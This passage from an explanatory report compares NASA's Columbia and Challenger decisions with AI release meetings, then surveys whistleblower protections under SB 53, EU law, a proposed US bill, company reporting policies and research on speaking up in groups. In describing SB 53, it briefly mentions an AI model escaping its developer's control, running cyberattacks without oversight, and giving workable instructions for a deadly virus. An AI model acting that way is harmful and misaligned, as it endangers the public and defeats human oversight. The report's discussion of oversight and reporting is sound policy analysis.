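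It was therefore probably too late for a rescue by the time of the engineers' most famous silences, and people did speak up on 17, 19 and 21 January. An earlier silence, in late 2002, might have mattered most. Foam had hit another shuttle during launch, and at a review before the following flight, officials argued it was safe to keep flying because foam had never caused serious damage. Neither Ham nor her boss objected. During Columbia's flight, Ham wrote to him that this reasoning "was lousy then and still is".

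Rocha thinks nobody will ever know whether NASA could have saved Columbia and its crew. The record does support the more modest conclusion that silence helped managers stay confident about something they had not checked.

### What NASA changed

By 2011, according to Rocha, the mission management team met every day during a flight. It had met only five times during Columbia's 16 days in orbit, although the rules required daily meetings. The director of engineering or a deputy now sat on the team. Engineers could submit concerns on anonymous forms or appeal to the head of NASA, and detailed pictures were available on every flight. NASA also set up a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme, kept another shuttle ready for a rescue, and supplied crews with repair kits.

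It is hard to measure how much these changes helped. The next shuttle flight lost another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flying again to redesign the tank, BTW Media reports. The shuttles flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident. But NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and if nothing had improved, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 67%. NASA also changed its equipment and its meetings at the same time, so the safety record can't show which change helped.

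Ralph Roe, one of the managers who had seen no need for pictures, later became NASA's chief engineer. He told Federal News Network that an independent assessment group set up after the accident had completed more than 1,000 assessments in 20 years and that it had had a tremendous impact. Roe is not a neutral judge, since the interviewer referred to the group as his organisation.

Rocha was less optimistic. He wrote that managers were eager to listen immediately after the accident, but that by 2011 "one has to be quite assertive" to disagree. He also saw a subtle return of the expectation that engineers prove a flight unsafe. This is one engineer's impression, though he had more reason than most to notice such a change. In a history newsletter twenty years after the accident, NASA (2023) was still reminding leaders to hear other people's input before giving their own view.

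### How far the comparison with AI goes

The 1986 Challenger accident is a closer match for a meeting about releasing an AI model, because the people involved could still have stopped the launch. The night before, engineers at the contractor Thiokol recommended a delay because cold weather might damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. A NASA manager challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Someone asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. Challenger launched the next day and broke apart after 73 seconds. The Board notes that engineers who still objected later said that management's authority had intimidated them and that they lacked the numbers to argue further.

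Columbia had to return before its supplies ran out, but an AI company can usually postpone a model's release for a week and rerun a test. Speaking up is more likely to prevent harm when a delay is this simple. The company can also withdraw a released model that runs on its own computers, though it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

The hazard from an AI model is harder to identify than the damage to Columbia. The shuttle had a hole in a known part of its wing, which a photograph or a spacewalk might have revealed. If a flawed test makes an AI model look safer than it is, the model may never cause serious harm, or it may help a criminal months later without anyone tracing this to the test. Managers could reasonably disagree about how long to delay a release for a risk like that.

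NASA's engineers stayed silent even though they had no unvested shares and NASA had no competitor about to launch first. This suggests that an AI company could remove the financial risks of speaking up and its employees could still stay silent in meetings. But NASA was under schedule pressure. It had promised to launch a major part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and its managers had no spare time left in the schedule. An AI company racing a rival may face similar pressure, with its revenue and its employees' wealth also at stake.

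Investigators studied the Columbia meetings because the flight ended in disaster. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights that landed safely, and nobody studied the meetings about those flights as closely. People at AI companies may likewise have stayed silent in many release meetings that led to no harm, so one accident can't show how often silence is dangerous.

NASA's procedures required an outside investigation, which began within two hours of NASA losing contact with Columbia. The Board had 13 members and more than 120 staff, who spent nearly seven months examining over 30,000 documents and conducting more than 200 interviews. If they had relied on the official minutes of the 24 January meeting, they would not have known that anyone had discussed the foam. After a harmful AI release, outsiders might have only what the company chose to publish or a court forced it to hand over.

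## Legal protection and company channels for AI workers who report concerns

Staff may know about a dangerous AI system long before investigators do. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some of them from punishment for reporting what they know. Lawmakers wrote it for whistleblowers, but it can also cover what an employee tells her manager in a meeting.

### Who can use SB 53

The law, signed in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53 does not protect an engineer who builds a bank's chatbot on top of another company's model, even though she might call herself an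 AI worker in a survey.

Staff may not know whether their employer qualifies, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI labs, also listed Google and Anthropic among the companies covered by California or EU rules. Anthropic has published a framework for complying with SB 53, so it evidently expects the law to cover it.

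The strongest protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an incident could be a model escaping control and killing someone, or a stolen model causing injury. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could cover only a few safety specialists or a large share of the company, including everyone who works on information security, and a court may have to decide which. The protection doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities.

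A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The company has broken SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, public reports and incidents.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. This is a high bar. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York, by contrast, protects people who report a danger to even one person.

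She can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, anyone at the company with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists are not on the list. The company cannot retaliate against her for telling anyone on the list, or use a contract or policy to stop her.

### Three objections in the release meeting

SB 53 doesn't require a report to be in writing. If an engineer objects in a meeting her manager attends, she has told someone with authority over her. Whether the law protects her also depends on her job and on what she says.

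Suppose a worker says in a meeting that a model's 98% refusal rate is inflated because the model saw some of the test questions in training. If the test covers everyday requests, such as how to shoplift, the danger is far from catastrophic and a wrong score breaks no law, so SB 53 doesn't protect her. Neither does section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal.

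That could change if the company uses the score in public. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Before the meeting, the company could publish a flawed score about weapons risks and honestly believe it. It would find that harder to argue once the head of product had heard the engineer's objection, so managers have a legal reason to listen to her. (A cynical manager might instead prefer that nobody raised such doubts.)

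Suppose a company's published safety framework promises a test with unseen questions before every release, and an employee thinks her team reused old ones. State law requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks, so a breach would be illegal. Any employee can report it under section 1102.5, whether or not safety is part of her job, so this employee's objection is probably protected.

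However, SB 53 refers to a developer that "has violated" the rules, so a company could argue that it hasn't broken its promise until it releases the model. A court might disagree, since the law tells judges to interpret it liberally. But the engineer's legal protection is more certain after the release than in the meeting, when she could still prevent the release.

A worker also needs to know which document the company has violated. Anthropic has both a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary, and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it names as its framework for SB 53. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not by itself violate the framework that the law requires Anthropic to follow.

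**She has evidence of catastrophic danger.** She has seen the model give a tester workable instructions, unavailable elsewhere, for producing a deadly virus. If her job is to test for such dangers, SB 53 protects her when she tells her manager, even if the company has broken no rule. She needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, but she doesn't have to prove that more than 50 people would be hurt. If her job is to make the model run faster and she came across the test results by chance, she is probably not a covered employee and would need to point to a violation of the law to be protected.

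| Her objection | If she is a covered employee | If she is another employee | If she is a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test score is unreliable | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| The company has breached its published framework | Probably protected | Probably protected | Not protected |
| The model poses a catastrophic danger, but no rule has been broken | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

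Most of the concerns behind the 82% in the Movchan survey probably belong in the first row, because the question covered accuracy and capability as well as safety. So the law may do little about ordinary silence in meetings, even at the companies it covers.

The engineer may also have trouble proving what she said. NASA's official minutes left out the discussion of the foam that struck Columbia, and a product team's notes could easily leave out one remark expressing doubt. A short email to her manager after the meeting would give her a record.

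### If the company punishes her anyway

If an engineer sues under SB 53, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If the evidence on this point is unclear, the company loses. Outsiders can't settle this question for the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, because the company holds most of the evidence.

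A judge can also act before the case ends, for example by ordering the company to take her back temporarily. The part of the law that deals most directly with silence requires the judge, when deciding whether to do so, to consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights.

The fines for retaliation are small. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaches of SB 53's other rules. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A lawsuit is a bigger threat to the company, because an engineer who sues could win damages and her legal fees. But she would have to spend months or years in a dispute with one of the few companies that employ people like her.

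Large frontier developers must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report these dangers and violations anonymously. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

A covered employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel properly, have her identity leak, and then have no claim under this part of the law. Her identity might be easy to work out. For example, if only four people know how a safety test works, an anonymous report about its questions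 probably came from one of them.

The law requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, with notices at work or in writing every year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed this requirement, though she criticized the law as a whole.

It is too early to say how many people have used SB 53. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about reports from covered employees. The employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

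Workers may also doubt that reporting to the government would help. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey of staff at frontier developers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concern and act on it. The unanimity may reflect a small sample, and AIWI may attract people who already distrust official channels. But the same belief that speaking up is futile kept people quiet in other workplaces, and a ban on retaliation doesn't address it.

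### European protection and the proposed federal law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of many European laws. Since 2 August 2026, these have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. On the same day, the European Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). As of December 2026, both the protection and the powers are in force, although artificialintelligenceact.eu had warned that some member states might apply the protection late.

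The European rules protect contractors and suppliers as well as employees, so they cover more people than SB 53, and they don't require a worker to foresee 50 deaths. The report does have to concern a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them using up-to-date methods, so a company that knowingly relied on a contaminated test might be in breach.

A remark in a meeting is less clearly protected under the European rules. The Directive protects people who report through appropriate channels, and a company could argue that a question to the head of product was part of a normal discussion rather than a report. An engineer in Dublin would be safer if she also told the person her employer designated to receive reports. An engineer in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would have to rely on British law.

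She could also go directly to the Commission's AI Office, which accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a company that provides or uses AI. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office should tell people who report what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A response in that time is useful for a lasting problem but comes far too late for a launch next week.

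The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. As introduced, it would protect current and former workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill would also cover reports to a supervisor, so the engineer could be protected in any state for objecting in the release meeting.

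Twenty-two groups had written in support of the bill by 2025, according to Senator Grassley's office. But according to LegisLetter's page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. It has not become law since. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

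Other federal laws help only in particular cases. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it doesn't protect those who tell only their employer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor. Anthropic's staff therefore gained this protection when the company went public in November 2026.

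### What three companies tell their staff

A company can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised on 12 January, lets employees, contractors and interns report misconduct or any good-faith concern that the company's AI could cause harm. Its examples include misleading outputs and gaps in the launch process, so all three of the engineer's objections would qualify, including her doubt about the score, which California law does not protect.

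OpenAI staff can report concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line" run by the compliance team, and the company can reply without learning who they are. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, investigate it, and give an update within 30 days. Safety concerns get a different review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may then leave the decision alone or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee.

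That question suits the release meeting because the head of product is about to decide without knowing that the test may be contaminated. But the engineer can't require the board's committee to hear her, and the policy describes no appeal if the compliance team decides the launch is being handled properly.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which staff can report anonymously. The company also describes an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for safety suggestions. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called the policy partial because of its limited scope.

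Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. In its code of conduct, Google lists people employees and contractors can approach and promises they won't suffer for it. The company gave more detail privately to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used these answers to score the company's policy alongside those of eight other companies. The table shows the Institute's scores out of 10.

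| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct and any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's general code of conduct; the rest is not public |
| Anonymous reports with replies | Yes | Yes | Scored 0 |
| Who investigates | Compliance team with experts; scored 3 for an impartial recipient | Scored 5 for an impartial recipient | Scored 8 for an impartial recipient |
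| Separate route for complaints about senior executives | Scored 10 | Scored 0 | Scored 10 |
| Published figures on use | None | None | None |
| Overall score | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The overall scores are too close to rank the three companies. The Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes exactly that. With full marks for this item, OpenAI's total would be 5.6. Google's score also depends on answers that prospective employees can't find in a policy before they accept a job.

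A good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta scored 4.7, yet it obtained an arbitration ruling that bars its former director Sarah Wynn-Williams from disparaging the company or promoting her memoir about it. She faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaks the ruling. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers about nine months after it published its revised policy, though it says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns.

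It is also unclear whether a worker could enforce these promises in court. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff are employed "at will", meaning the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. OpenAI's policy also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. This exclusion is reasonable, since an employee who reports a concern can still be bad at her job, but a manager could use it to punish her with a poor performance review.

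### The campaign to publish company policies

In July 2025, AIWI and its partners launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies. According to Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German nonprofit that hosts AIWI, the campaign asked frontier developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, then evidence of how well those policies work. Only OpenAI had published its policy by then, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its policy in December. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

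*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, found that OpenAI's new policy at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy still did not promise the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them anyway. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement the campaign caused, because OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI's comments arrived.

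The campaign has had no visible success with its second request. The Future of Life Institute scored all nine companies 0 for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work. Some larger companies in other industries publish annual whistleblowing statistics, and the Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples.

A raw count of reports would be hard to interpret, since a company with only three reports might have few problems or staff who are afraid to report them. The Institute suggests a better measure, an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of its entries for the nine companies includes such a survey. A company that published one, with the questions and the response rate, would give the public much better evidence about its staff than the Movchan survey does.

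AIWI advises workers to get independent legal advice before using any internal channel for a serious concern. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that workers who tell only their employer can still face retaliation, but not that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator. If 95% of all whistleblowers reported internally, for example, 90% of the cases would be slightly less than their share.

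### What might change the meeting itself

Formal channels deal with a concern after someone has decided to report it, and they give other people in a meeting no reason to behave differently. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary discussions, including those about launches. Experiments, mostly in medicine and with students, suggest some ways to make it easier to raise concerns in these discussions.

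The most senior person's behaviour can strongly affect whether others speak up. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking. The surgeon then deliberately made a mistake during a simulated operation. Of the encouraged students, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the 52-point gap, but with so few students, the margin of error is about 22 points either way. The experiment can't show how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from discouragement, because no students had a neutral surgeon. The students also had no shares or careers at stake in the simulation.

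**Training people to speak up** has worked less well. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) describes a workshop tested on 71 practising anaesthetists. In a simulated operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them something to challenge. Those who had taken the workshop first were not significantly more likely to speak up in any of the three situations. These experienced doctors presumably knew how to object already, so teaching them how may not have addressed what was stopping them. An AI company that sends its engineers on a similar course should not expect much from it unless their managers change too.

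Asking for criticism may not be enough either. In a field experiment for *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (2022), Coutifaris and Grant randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had received. A year later, psychological safety was higher in teams whose leaders had shared criticism, but asking for feedback had no lasting effect. When the head of product asks whether anyone has concerns, as Ham did at NASA, she might learn more if she first described a launch she had got wrong.

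Written comments before the discussion should help with pressure from the group. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of several lines matched another in length after everyone else in the room had deliberately given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, this fell to about a quarter of that rate. If everyone writes down their doubts before anyone speaks, an engineer with concerns may discover she has an ally.

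The second problem is that groups often fail to use information that only one member has. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* and found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer when members each held different pieces of the evidence than when everyone had all of it. The engineer's knowledge of the training data is this kind of information. The studies show why a team should collect it, but they don't directly test written comments, and nobody seems to have tested written comments in AI release meetings.

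In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned at the start which option the others preferred paid less attention to the evidence. A chair who begins by collecting votes on the release could therefore make the discussion worse. It would be better for the chair to ask everyone to write down what could make the 98% wrong, then read out the answers without names.

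An assigned critic, often called a devil's advocate, has a mixed record. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups with an assigned critic produced better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again, which may be why companies don't keep assigning critics. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, found that someone who really disagreed prompted more original thinking from the rest of the group than an assigned critic did.

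Making the engineer the assigned critic would give her a safe way to speak. But if the role went to someone who knew nothing about the training data, he might ask clever questions and miss the actual problem. Everyone else might also assume the critic had covered any problems. A team could reduce these risks by choosing a critic who knows the test but didn't design it, and by still collecting written doubts from everyone.

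These practices depend on someone being able to act on the concerns people raise. Engineers who write down serious doubts before three launches and see no test rerun will probably stop writing them down. The chair could agree in advance what kind of doubt is enough to trigger a rerun, so that engineers don't need proof that only the rerun could provide.

### Leaks, trade secrets and false alarms

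Companies worry that stronger protection will encourage leaks. OpenAI distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, and argues that secrecy about its technology matters for national security.

This is a good argument against protecting every disclosure, but SB 53 is narrower. It protects reports to managers and government authorities, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. An objection in a release meeting takes no information out of the company. Good internal channels may also reduce leaks, since someone who gets a serious answer from her employer has less reason to call a reporter.

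False alarms are a more practical worry. Many sincere concerns will be wrong, and checking them takes time. If, to use invented numbers, one in 20 doubts about safety tests revealed a real flaw and each doubt cost $20,000 to check, the company would spend an average of $400,000 to find one flaw. The checks would be worthwhile if releasing the model with the flaw would cost more than that on average, which seems likely for a serious flaw in a widely used model but not for a trivial one. A company can also sort concerns quickly and save the expensive checks for those that could change a decision. OpenAI's policy does not protect knowingly false reports, and neither does SB 53, which requires reasonable cause.

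A harder objection is that employees could abuse the protection. Someone who expects to lose her job for poor work might report a concern first, and the company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She would still need reasonable cause for the report and some evidence that it contributed to her dismissal. Even so, a few companies will probably keep or pay off people they had good reason to dismiss. They can limit this by recording performance problems when they arise. Under the weaker standard that many employers would prefer, a company could more easily dismiss an engineer for raising a valid concern, because it holds nearly all the evidence.
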